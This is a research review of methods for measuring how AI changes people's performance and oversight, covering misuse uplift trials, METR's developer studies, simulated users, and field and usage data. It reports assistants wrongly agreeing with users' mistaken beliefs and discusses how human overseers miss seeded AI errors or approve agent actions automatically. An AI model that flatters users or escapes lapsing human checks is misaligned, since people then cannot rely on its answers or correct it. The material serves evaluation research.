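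Studies of misuse usually need proxy tasks as well. Hong and colleagues' participants did five laboratory tasks that model parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one process, so even complete success would not have shown that they could carry out a real project. Failure is also hard to interpret because, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out, AI that doesn't help with one route to an attack may still help with routes the study left out.

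Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check proxy tasks. Researchers would rate tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then test whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. As an example, they suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25, which is a low threshold because it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in uplift. Researchers still have to assume that the pattern extends to the most dangerous tasks, since nobody can safely run them.

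### Skill, model updates and control groups

Differences in people's skill with AI matter more in a small trial, because a few skilled users can shift an arm's average. The interviewees suggested measuring skill during recruitment, adjusting for it in the analysis or training everyone first. Hong and colleagues gave all participants a four-hour course on using language models before assigning them to arms. Skill and habits still varied. Some people in the AI arm barely used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image. For one task, growing cells, the researchers could test whether heavier users did better. They found no clear benefit, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one.

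Training also changes what the study measures. One interviewee complained that people often confuse how well users do with a model today and how well they would do after several years of practice. A trial with little training better shows how users perform now, while one with a lot of training better shows what a determined user could achieve.

A model can also change during a study. One interviewee's team noticed that the model they planned to test refused more requests after an update, and they could no longer get the earlier version. If everyone in the AI arm gets an update on the same day, the comparison between arms stays fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If some people finish before the update and others start after it, differences between them may come from the update.

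Hong and colleagues let participants use new models as companies released them. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before, so the results mostly concern older models. In the biology uplift study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through data collection. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

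The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted developers to keep a fixed version available for the length of a study, which would make the result easier to interpret but no more current. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift for new versions from their benchmark scores, using past trials to estimate the relationship. But they list only nine uplift figures, from different kinds of task, which is far too few for a prediction based on several benchmarks. ChatBench is another reason for caution, since benchmark scores there predicted people's results with AI only moderately well.

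People in the control group may use AI even when the rules forbid it. Hong and colleagues blocked AI websites on the laptops they provided and kept the two groups in separate rooms, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group still admitted in an exit survey that they had used some AI. Zhang and colleagues logged AI use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They paid most participants in the written tasks by the hour with no bonus for accuracy, so participants had little reason to cheat. However, people may also try less hard without a bonus.

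Some interviewees recommended an "amnesty" after the study, in which people can admit to breaking the rules without losing pay, so that researchers can exclude their data. But excluding these people can bias the comparison, because they may be the ones who found the task hardest. A safer method is to analyze everyone in their assigned arm and divide the difference in results between the arms by the difference in the share of people who used AI. For example, if everyone in one arm and 10% of the other used AI, a measured benefit of 18 points becomes 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 points. This assumes that people report their AI use honestly and that being assigned to an arm affects results only through AI use.

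### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows how much researchers can learn from a few people who do many tasks. Its 16 developers worked on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and improve) and had an average of five years' experience on them.

The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, averaging two hours per task.

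Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. A survey of the same 16 people would have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown.

If each of the 16 developers had worked only with AI or only without it, the trial could have reliably detected only a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. Because 246 tasks were randomly assigned instead, it could detect a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations, provided that AI affects all developers about equally or that the result is meant to apply only to these 16.

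The forecasts also helped because, by chance, the AI group contained tasks that the developers had expected to take slightly longer. Without adjusting for this, the slowdown would have appeared to be 34%. The adjustment is fair because the developers made their forecasts before the coin flip.

Sixteen developers are a small sample, even if each completes many tasks. Becker and colleagues did not account in their main confidence interval for the chance that another 16 developers would have responded differently. When they did, the interval became somewhat wider. About three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so one or two unusual people did not produce the average slowdown.

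The researchers also checked screen recordings for cheating and found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden. At that rate, cheating would have hidden only about one-twentieth of the effect.

### Developers who do not want to work without AI

The developers in that trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models from before mid-2025. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with better tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that the new experiment's results were too unreliable to show how much AI was helping.

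The experiment covered more than 800 tasks. Returning developers were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR (2026) thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were often missing from the experiment.

A growing share of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more of them to decline. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", when the same tasks would have taken that developer 20 hours by hand.

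Suppose AI halves the time needed for 40% of tasks and cuts it by 5% for the rest, for an average saving of 23%. If developers keep every task in the first group out of the experiment, the measured saving will be 5%, however many tasks are included. Random assignment cannot fix this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

Some data were lost after tasks had been randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they could not say how long a single task had taken.

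METR considered several new designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on all their tasks would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer people might agree to take part, and the experiment could no longer compare people with themselves. Giving everyone the same task would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but the researchers would then be studying work they had chosen themselves.

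METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, so the pilot measures the gain from one model to another, not the gain over having no AI. It covers only one task, and the speed-up could be quite different for other research work.

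### Repeated measures and crossover designs

Repeated measures, in which each person does many tasks under each condition, are often the most efficient way to use a small group. If each of n people does k tasks, half with AI and half without, then

variance of the average effect = σ²(effect across people)/n + 4σ²(rest)/(nk)

This assumes that people get different tasks and that doing one task does not affect performance on the next. Suppose AI's effect on the chance of success varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the remaining variance is 0.20 per task.

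| People | Tasks per person | Total tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 256 | 6.7 points |
| 16 | 160 | 2,560 | 4.1 points |
| 64 | 16 | 1,024 | 3.4 points |

Giving each person ten times as many tasks reduces the standard error less than testing four times as many people. With 16 people, the standard error cannot fall below about 3.8 points, because extra tasks do not average out the differences between people.

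In a crossover design, each person completes one block of tasks with AI and another without it. Half of the people start with AI and half without, so practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally. A crossover needs only (1 − r)/2 times as many people as a design that gives each person a single block, where r is the correlation between a person's scores in the two blocks. If r is 0.5, a quarter as many people are enough. With 110 people, a crossover could then reliably detect a difference of about 13 points, instead of the 27 points detectable with a single block per person.

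The main danger is carry-over that affects one order more than the other. Suppose AI raises scores by 20 points, but people who start with AI learn from it and keep 10 of those points when they switch to working without it. The difference between blocks is 20 points for people who start without AI and 10 for people who start with it, so the measured benefit averages 15 points instead of 20. Carry-over can also exaggerate the benefit. Becker and colleagues note that developers who rely on AI may get worse at working without it, which would make AI look more useful.

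A long break between blocks may reduce carry-over, but people will still remember some of what they learned. Researchers can check for carry-over by comparing people who did the blocks in one order with people who did them in the other, but a small trial has too few people to do this well. In an oversight test, finding a seeded error may also make people suspicious for the rest of the session. In the coding-agent experiment, people fixed nearly twice as many hidden errors in the second round as in the first.

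Switching between conditions task by task makes it easier to balance gradual changes, such as improvement with practice, across the conditions, but the order should be random. Zhang and colleagues switched ten novices between AI and no AI in a fixed pattern. People who know which condition comes next can pick an easier task for it or put the work off until they feel fresh.

### Stopping rules

When each participant is costly, researchers may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result makes false alarms more likely. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%.

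Researchers can avoid this by scheduling the checks and setting a stricter threshold before the study starts. Under one common rule, a trial with a single check halfway stops early only if the difference is at least 2.8 standard errors from zero. If it continues, the final threshold is 1.98 instead of 1.96, so the early check makes a real effect only slightly harder to detect. In a trial planned for 110 people, the difference after 55 would have to be about 38 percentage points, so the rule reduces the number of participants only when the effect is very large. Trials that stop early also tend to overestimate the effect, because they are more likely to stop when chance has exaggerated it.

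A stopping rule can reduce recruitment only if some results arrive before other participants begin. It could not have done so in Hong and colleagues' trial, because all 153 people started together. Starting them in batches would have let the researchers learn from the first group, but later groups would have used newer models.

Researchers sometimes have to stop a test early for a reason they did not foresee. Zhang and colleagues ended one set of questions early because some participants had found the questions online. The researchers collecting the data had not seen the results, so they could not have based the decision on which arm was ahead.

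### Partial pooling across people and studies

Suppose five radiologists each review scans containing ten seeded errors, and their employer wants to know how good each of them is. Their own scores are unreliable because ten errors are so few. Giving all five the group average would ignore real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each score part of the way towards the average:

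pooled estimate = group average + w × (own score − group average)

w = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + chance variance)

The radiologists catch 60% of the errors on average, so chance alone gives each score a variance of about 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 10 = 0.024. The variance of the five scores is 0.050, which leaves 0.026 for real differences between the radiologists, so w = 0.026 ÷ 0.050 = 0.52.

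| Radiologist | Errors caught | Own score | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 90% | 76% |
| B | 7 of 10 | 70% | 65% |
| C | 6 of 10 | 60% | 60% |
| D | 5 of 10 | 50% | 55% |
| E | 3 of 10 | 30% | 44% |

The best guess for a sixth radiologist is 60%, with a standard deviation of about 19 points. That standard deviation is a rough estimate, because five people are too few to measure precisely how much radiologists differ.

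The method assumes that researchers have no reason to expect one person to do better than another. If A is a specialist and the others are trainees, the calculation lowers A's score too much. It can also make a person who really is unusual look more typical, since it treats part of any extreme score as luck.

The blogger TFD (2026) applied this kind of model to METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. For the developers and tasks in the experiment, the model estimated an average speed-up of 7%, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. TFD also made a rough estimate of 20% by assuming that half of the developers and tasks were missing and would have shown large gains, but stressed that nobody can truly correct for data that do not exist.

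Researchers can pool tasks or whole studies in the same way. In Hong and colleagues' trial, no single task gave a clear result in the main analysis, so they later pooled all five. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This makes a very large benefit unlikely but leaves open whether AI helped at all.

That estimate assumes the five tasks are examples of one broader kind. The conversations give some reason to doubt this, because the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembling DNA. An average over both kinds of task may not describe either one. Pooling separate studies requires the same assumption about their participants, tasks and models. It also requires including unpublished studies, because their results may differ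 from those of published ones.

### Making rare events more common

Hong and colleagues based their sample size on expected success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. But only 5 of 76 people without AI and 4 of 77 with it completed the three main tasks. Detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate without AI would take more than 600 people at 80% power.

One remedy is to measure something that happens more often than final success. Hong and colleagues divided four of their tasks into 22 steps. The completion rate was higher in the AI arm than in the control arm for 21 of those steps. The same people did all the steps, so the 21 results are not independent, and they matter only if progress leads to success. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA, where the control arm did better even though the AI arm had been ahead at every earlier step.

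Rare success also makes it hard to interpret the measure that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that AI has given people a new ability. But if none of the eight people in a control arm succeeded, the true success rate without AI could still be 31%.

To test oversight, researchers can plant errors in the AI's outputs, provided these are about as hard to notice as real ones. But people may become more watchful if errors are more common in the test than at work. A large crowd can avoid this because each person needs to see only one error, but a small group cannot. At a rate of one error in 50 outputs, ten experts would each have to review 1,000 outputs to see 20 errors. As a compromise, researchers can give each expert some sessions with many errors and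 some with few, in random order, and measure how much the catch rate falls when errors are rarer. They then have to assume the trend continues down to the error rate at work.

### Kinds of user who were never sampled

Running more trials per person cannot reveal a type of user who was never in the study. If a type makes up 10% of the population, a random sample of 16 people has a 19% chance of including nobody of that type. For a type that makes up 5%, the chance is 44%.

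Testing one person of a given type is not much better than testing none. In METR's 2025 trial, only one developer seemed to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor, the main AI tool. That developer was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might turn the slowdown into a gain. After the paper was published online, a second developer corrected their reported experience to more than 100 hours. That developer was slower with AI, and including them reduced the group's speed-up to about zero.

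With so few places, researchers may do better to choose people who differ as much as possible than to take the first volunteers. Two heavy AI users, two occasional users and two people who avoid AI can show that a tool causes different problems for each group, but not how common those problems are. Researchers should also ask people who decline to take part why. METR learned from talking to developers that its experiment was losing the people who valued AI most, which the timing data from those who stayed could not have shown.

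## Simulated users in place of people

A simulated user is a language model that plays the part of a person using an AI system. Researchers give it a goal, such as changing a flight, and it exchanges messages with the system under test until it ends the conversation or reaches a limit. It can play any kind of user researchers can describe, including people who never sign up for studies. Researchers have compared simulated and real users on several tasks and reached quite different conclusions about whether the simulated ones can replace people.

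### How a language model plays a user

The simplest method is a role prompt, which tells an ordinary chatbot model that it is a human user with a certain goal. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tried a basic role prompt and two variations. One variation opened the conversation with a real person's message, and the other added a randomly chosen persona to the prompt, such as an impatient user who wants short answers.

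Another method is to build a profile from a real person's behaviour. For *SimulatorArena* (2025), Dou, Galley and colleagues had GPT-4o read people's conversations with chatbots and describe each person's habits, such as message length and how often they asked for clarification. GPT-4o then played that person, using the profile but not the original messages. People working on maths problems wrote about 16 words per message. GPT-4o wrote about 90 when it had only a role prompt, and 24 when it also had a profile of how the person interacted. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) replaces the written profile with a list of numbers computed from the real conversation.

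Researchers can also train a model on the users' side of real conversations, so that it learns to predict what a person would write next. Suh and colleagues did this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots.

### Cost, speed and rare kinds of user

In the SimulatorArena tests, a maths conversation cost $5.33 with a person and about 9 cents with a profile-based simulator. Researchers could therefore collect about 190 human conversations or 11,000 simulated ones for $1,000. Simulated conversations can also run in parallel, so a developer could test a new model within hours of finishing it.

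Simulation also makes tests easier to repeat. Dou and colleagues used one fixed set of profiles and tasks to compare 18 assistants. Real people would remember the tasks after the first few assistants, and if each assistant had a new group, the groups would differ from one another. Simulated patients can also follow dangerous advice without anyone getting hurt.

Even a large crowd test includes few users of a rare type, but a simulator can generate 300 of them. However, researchers have few real members of a rare group to check the simulator against. According to *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024), language models of the time most readily expressed the opinions of liberal, highly educated people with high incomes, and were worse at expressing those of older, religious or widowed people. Simulating 300 widowed people may therefore provide little more information than a single stereotype.

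### Simulated customers who are too easy to help

The largest direct comparison covers customer service. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people through Prolific to play customers dealing with an AI agent in 165 airline and shopping tasks. They then had 31 simulators do the same tasks with the same agent.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. With most of the general-purpose models simulating users, it succeeded more often, in up to 77.8% of tasks. At 77.8%, a developer would see only about three-fifths as many failures as with people.

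The simulated customers were more cooperative than people and gave more of the necessary details at once. The table compares people's messages with those of GPT-4o playing the customer.

| Kind of message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29% | 1% |
| Polite | 15% | 49% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7% | 15% |
| Tries a different approach | 8% | 19% |

Zhou, Sun and colleagues counted these by matching words and phrases, so the figures are approximate. The people were also playing a role, and real customers with their own money at stake might be even less patient.

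An automatic check counted these tasks as successful if it found the right entries in a database, but people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. The simulators' answers to the survey at the end also differ from people's judgments. GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the agent were too high by 18% of the scale.

The researchers tried to make the simulators more realistic with a new prompt based on their findings. In a test on 50 tasks, some habits became more human, but the overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models that other teams had trained to imitate people also did poorly. The agent succeeded less often with them than with real people, probably because these models had trouble following the task instructions. One of them sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

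Suh and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about trained simulators, which they used to train assistants. They trained copies of a small assistant, each by having it interact with a different simulator. Then 283 people compared the assistants two at a time on writing tasks, choosing the reply they preferred at each step. People preferred the assistant trained with a role-prompted model to the original assistant 51% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat-trained simulator to the original 58% of the time.

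On an automated benchmark, using a larger model made the WildChat simulator a better practice partner but did not clearly improve the role-prompted simulator. This suggests that a more capable model does not necessarily simulate users more realistically.

The two studies probably disagree about trained simulators because customer service and open conversation require different things. A simulated airline customer has to keep track of booking details and limits on what to accept, while a simulated user chatting about a blog post only has to respond plausibly. Newer models may be able to do both. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a small model trained to play users scored 94.0 on an index of agreement with human conversations, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5, a much more capable general model. The index covers traits such as style, technical competence and pacing, so a simulator could score well on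 it and still notice errors that people miss.

### Ranking assistants and reproducing failures

SimulatorArena contains 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or on documents they wanted to write. People rated each assistant from 1 to 10. Dou and colleagues then ran the same tasks with simulated users and had GPT-4o rate the results. Giving the simulated users profiles raised the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

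These correlations compare averages over groups of conversations, such as all of one assistant's conversations about hard maths problems. Agreement on single conversations was much weaker.

| What is compared | Maths, rank correlation | Maths, ordinary correlation | Documents, rank correlation | Documents, ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
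| 27 group averages | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Nine assistants' averages | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

Averaging helps because people's experiences differ widely, and it cancels out much of that variation. The same maths problem was tried with the same assistant by 34 pairs of people, and in 35% of the pairs only one of the two solved it. No simulator could predict individual results perfectly when people vary this much. But each profile came from the conversation the simulator was trying to match, so predictions for new users would probably be worse.

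The document results also show that a simulator's accuracy in ranking assistants depends on how much the assistants differ. People gave two of the nine assistants clearly lower ratings and the other seven similar ones. The simulator's ratings separated the two weak assistants from the rest, which produced the high ordinary correlation of 0.93. The simulator ordered the other seven differently from people. The rank correlation was therefore only 0.37, and the ratings would have been little help to a developer choosing between two good assistants.

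Simulators are worse at showing how often people fail and on which tasks. In the Oxford trial of medical advice, Bean and colleagues also ran 300 conversations in which a language model played the patient, ten for each combination of scenario and chatbot. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human participants' results.

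The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. If each patient independently had an 80% chance of being right, all ten would get the same result only about 11% of the time. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern when ten language models took part in simulations of published experiments. The models' behaviour tended to cluster at two extremes, while people's clustered around a middle, and larger models did not reliably do better.

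The simulated patients' results also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher at choosing a course of action, real users scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores showed no relationship. These estimates are imprecise, with only ten scenarios per chatbot, but they don't support using simulated patients to find the cases where people need most help.

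A simulator can rank assistants correctly even if it makes all of them look too good. Suppose three assistants succeed with 40%, 55% and 70% of people, but with 60%, 75% and 90% of simulated users. The ranking is right, but the worst assistant's failure rate appears to be 40% instead of 60%.

The ranking goes wrong when the simulator inflates some assistants' scores more than others'. For example, one medical chatbot might ask about missing symptoms while another answers immediately. If simulated patients always list every symptom in their first message, asking questions won't raise the first chatbot's score. Real patients often leave symptoms out, so they would benefit from the questions.

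Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether four existing sets of measures for grading simulators would detect faults like this. They introduced ten faults, such as telling the simulated user to approve broken work or to favour one agent. None of the four sets detected more than six. All four missed the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranking, and some overall scores were higher for simulated users who accepted broken work. The researchers' own new set of measures detected all ten faults, but they had designed both the faults and the measures.

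They then compared six simulators on 351 real work sessions. The one from SimulatorArena agreed best with the reference ranking of agents, but another behaved more like real users. A simulator that works well for ranking agents may therefore be a poor choice for imitating users, and vice versa.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every subject area. If the two rankings differ, the developer should use the one from the tests with people.

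### Correcting many simulated answers with a few human ones

Researchers who already have some human results can use them to correct a simulator. The method, called prediction-powered inference, works even if the simulator is badly biased. Researchers test a random sample of n people and also simulate those same people doing the same tasks. Comparing the two shows how far off the simulator is. They then simulate N more people from the same population and calculate

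corrected estimate = H + λ × (S₂ − S₁)

Here H is the average human result, S₁ is the average simulated result for the people who were tested, and S₂ is the average simulated result for the N others. The weight λ sets how much the simulated results affect the estimate. If λ is 1, the formula gives S₂ plus the average difference between human and simulated results in the tested group. If λ is 0, the simulated results have no effect.

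Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the weight that makes the estimate most precise:

λ = r × (σ(human) ÷ σ(simulated)) ÷ (1 + n/N)

The σ's are the standard deviations of the human and simulated results, and r is the correlation between them across individual cases.

Suppose 200 people review an AI system's output and 44% catch a seeded error. Simulated versions of the same 200 catch it 70% of the time, and simulated versions of 10,000 others catch it 66% of the time. Based on the simulation, the 200 seem slightly better than average at catching errors. If r is 0.5, λ is also about 0.5, and the corrected estimate is 44% + 0.5 × (66% − 70%) = 42%. The simulator alone would have given an estimate of 66%.

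The correction reduces the standard error from 3.5 percentage points to 3.0, which makes the 200 people worth about 265. With unlimited simulated answers, the general formula is

effective number of people = n ÷ (1 − r²)

| Case-level correlation | Value of 200 people |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

As with adjusting for a baseline score, a correlation of 0.7 nearly doubles the effective sample, while 0.3 adds only about 10%. These are the largest gains possible, however many simulated answers researchers add. If r were 0.3 in the example and researchers set the weight λ to 1, the standard error would be about 4.1 points, larger than with the human answers alone. With only a dozen people, researchers can't estimate r or λ well enough to rely on the correction.

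The formula requires the correlation for single cases. In SimulatorArena's maths conversations, this was 0.40, which would make 200 people as informative as about 240. Mistakenly using the correlation of 0.95 between assistants' averages would raise that figure to about 2,000.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a 2024 result that calls for the same caution. GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the average effects of many survey experiments, but only weakly with the results of field experiments. Such predictions could help researchers decide which experiment to run, but the 0.85 correlation does not measure how well the model predicts any one person's answer.

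*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on two trials that encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19, one in Sweden and one in Ghana. Official records showed who had been vaccinated, so the simulators had to predict what people did, not just what they said. In Sweden, the best gain in precision was equivalent to adding 15% more people. A simple regression using four questions about attitudes to vaccines did almost as well. In Ghana, where the questionnaire had no such questions, the simulators were little help in predicting who would get vaccinated.

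The simulators were much worse at predicting the effect of an intervention. In Sweden, a cash payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants the researchers had set aside to test predictions. Four models trained on related studies predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o came close, with 4.2, but the trial's results were already public when OpenAI trained it, so its training data may have included them. Crowd tests with published results have the same problem, so a simulator that reproduces an old experiment may still fail on a new one.

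Prediction-powered inference corrects the simulator's errors but not a biased sample of people. The tested people and the extra simulated ones must represent the same population. If all 200 people in the example came from Prolific, simulating 10,000 other Prolific members would give a better estimate for Prolific members. If researchers simulated 10,000 members of the general public, they would have to assume that the simulator makes the same errors about the public as about Prolific members.

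### Simulated overseers and human lapses

Simulators are especially weak evidence about oversight, because people often miss errors for reasons that a language model does not share. People get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they spend longer watching for it. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes this as an effect of attention and physiology with no obvious counterpart in a language model. Unlike a model, people also get bored and want to stop working. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra work.

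*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates an overseer who gets worse over time by making the overseer's error rate follow an assumed fatigue curve. This is useful for testing software that decides which cases to send to a person. But if the curve assumes that accuracy falls sharply after an hour, hourly breaks will look useful in the simulation whether or not real overseers need them. The time a simulated overseer spends checking is no help either, because *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) found that a model's response times, unlike people's, were not a reliable guide to how it reasoned.

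Two studies from late 2026 come close to a direct test of simulated oversight. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared language models with 50 people from an earlier experiment, who had seen the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The people relied on 90% of confidently worded answers about college mathematics and 15% of hesitant ones. One model relied on 95% and 83%, and another always looked the answer up. The best model's rates differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points across 15 conditions. All of the models were small or fairly old, so newer ones might do better.

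In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) used WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly agreed or disagreed with a user's belief. Huang compared the user's real reply with one from Luna 6, an OpenAI model playing the user. A language model judged whether the assistant was right. The table shows how often each kind of user disputed what the assistant said.

| What the assistant did | Real users | Simulated users |
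|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the user and was right | 19% | 21% |
| Disagreed with the user and was wrong | 24% | 49% |
| Agreed with the user and was right | 7% | 16% |
| Agreed with the user and was wrong | 12% | 58% |

The simulated users responded strongly to whether the assistant was right, while real users barely did. When the assistant wrongly agreed with a user's belief, the simulator often corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, a real user kept defending a mistaken argument about black holes, while Luna explained what was wrong with it. In an oversight test, a simulator like this could catch many errors that real users would miss, because it has more knowledge than they do.

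When told to use only knowledge that the user had shown, Luna corrected its own side less often, but it still disputed the assistant's mistaken objections nearly as much as before. Two Claude models were closer to real users in how their replies changed when the assistant disagreed, but they disputed what the assistant said far more often overall.

The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the main judge of correctness came from the same family of models as Luna. When Claude judged a smaller set of disagreements, real users disputed 27% of the wrong ones and 14% of the right ones, compared with 50% and 25% for Luna. Huang also studied only people who replied, and someone who notices an error may close the window instead.

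Neither study measured lapses of attention, and no published test appears to do so directly. Such a test would have people and simulated users review the same outputs, with the same seeded errors, for several hours. Researchers could randomly vary how rare the errors were and when they appeared, then check whether the share of errors caught fell by similar amounts in both groups. A simulator that passed would still need testing on other kinds of work, since a model that can imitate tired loan officers may not be able to imitate tired radiologists.

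## Field tests, usage records and surveys

Researchers use field tests, software records of real use, interviews and surveys to study things like how carefully someone checks an AI system in their third month of using it at work. Simulated users can't show this because they don't get bored or rushed, and most experiments with people can't because they last a single session. When researchers study real use, though, they usually find it hard to tell which of the AI's outputs were wrong.

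### Field tests and NIST's ARIA programme

In a field test, hundreds or thousands of people use a system in near-natural conditions, then report what they thought of it and what they did next. Schwartz and colleagues want such tests to run for days or weeks so researchers can see how people adapt. They also call for random assignment and for not telling participants which version they have. Annotators then read the conversations and mark what went wrong. Developers would struggle to train a model on the test questions in advance, because nobody can predict what thousands of people will type.

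The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes field tests of regular use in its ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) programme. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) combines them with scripted prompts and attacks by people trying to make the system break its rules. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around a person's diet, or help plan a trip.

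*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings from a pilot with 19 field testers and 51 attackers, far smaller than the field tests that Schwartz and colleagues have in mind. After each task, field testers rated the information, said whether they trusted the application, and estimated how likely they were to watch the show, cook the meal or take the trip. Those estimates measure intentions, so researchers would need a later follow-up, like the one in the UK trial of personal advice from GPT-4o, to learn whether the testers did these things.

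NIST (2025) published example scores from 0 to 10 for three of the applications, with higher scores meaning more risk.

| Task | Annotators, scripted prompts | Annotators, field tests | Field testers' own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 0.72 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| TV without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

The scores can't be used to rank the applications, because each did a different task and the pilot did not measure uncertainty. Scores for the same application also differed between kinds of test. The meal planner, for example, looked much riskier with scripted prompts than in field tests. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators saw, that the scripted prompts may not resemble real use, or that this model may handle scripted prompts badly.

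For the television task, field testers gave the lowest possible risk score, 0, for spoilers, while annotators gave field-test conversations 3.26 for breaking the rules. The gap may be partly because the rules also forbade withholding harmless information, and users can't easily notice what an application has left out. In 111 of one set of 741 judgements, annotators could not decide whether an application had broken its rules.

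### Approvals and interruptions in Anthropic's records

Companies can observe customers using their products for everyday work, and can observe far more people than any field test. For example, in early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission before each action by default. Users could switch to automatic approval, and they could interrupt the agent while it worked.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by how many sessions they had completed. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

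Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and watch the agent, stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed that these users did not step in much more often. The rate at which users stepped in rose from 5% to 9%, which fits both descriptions.

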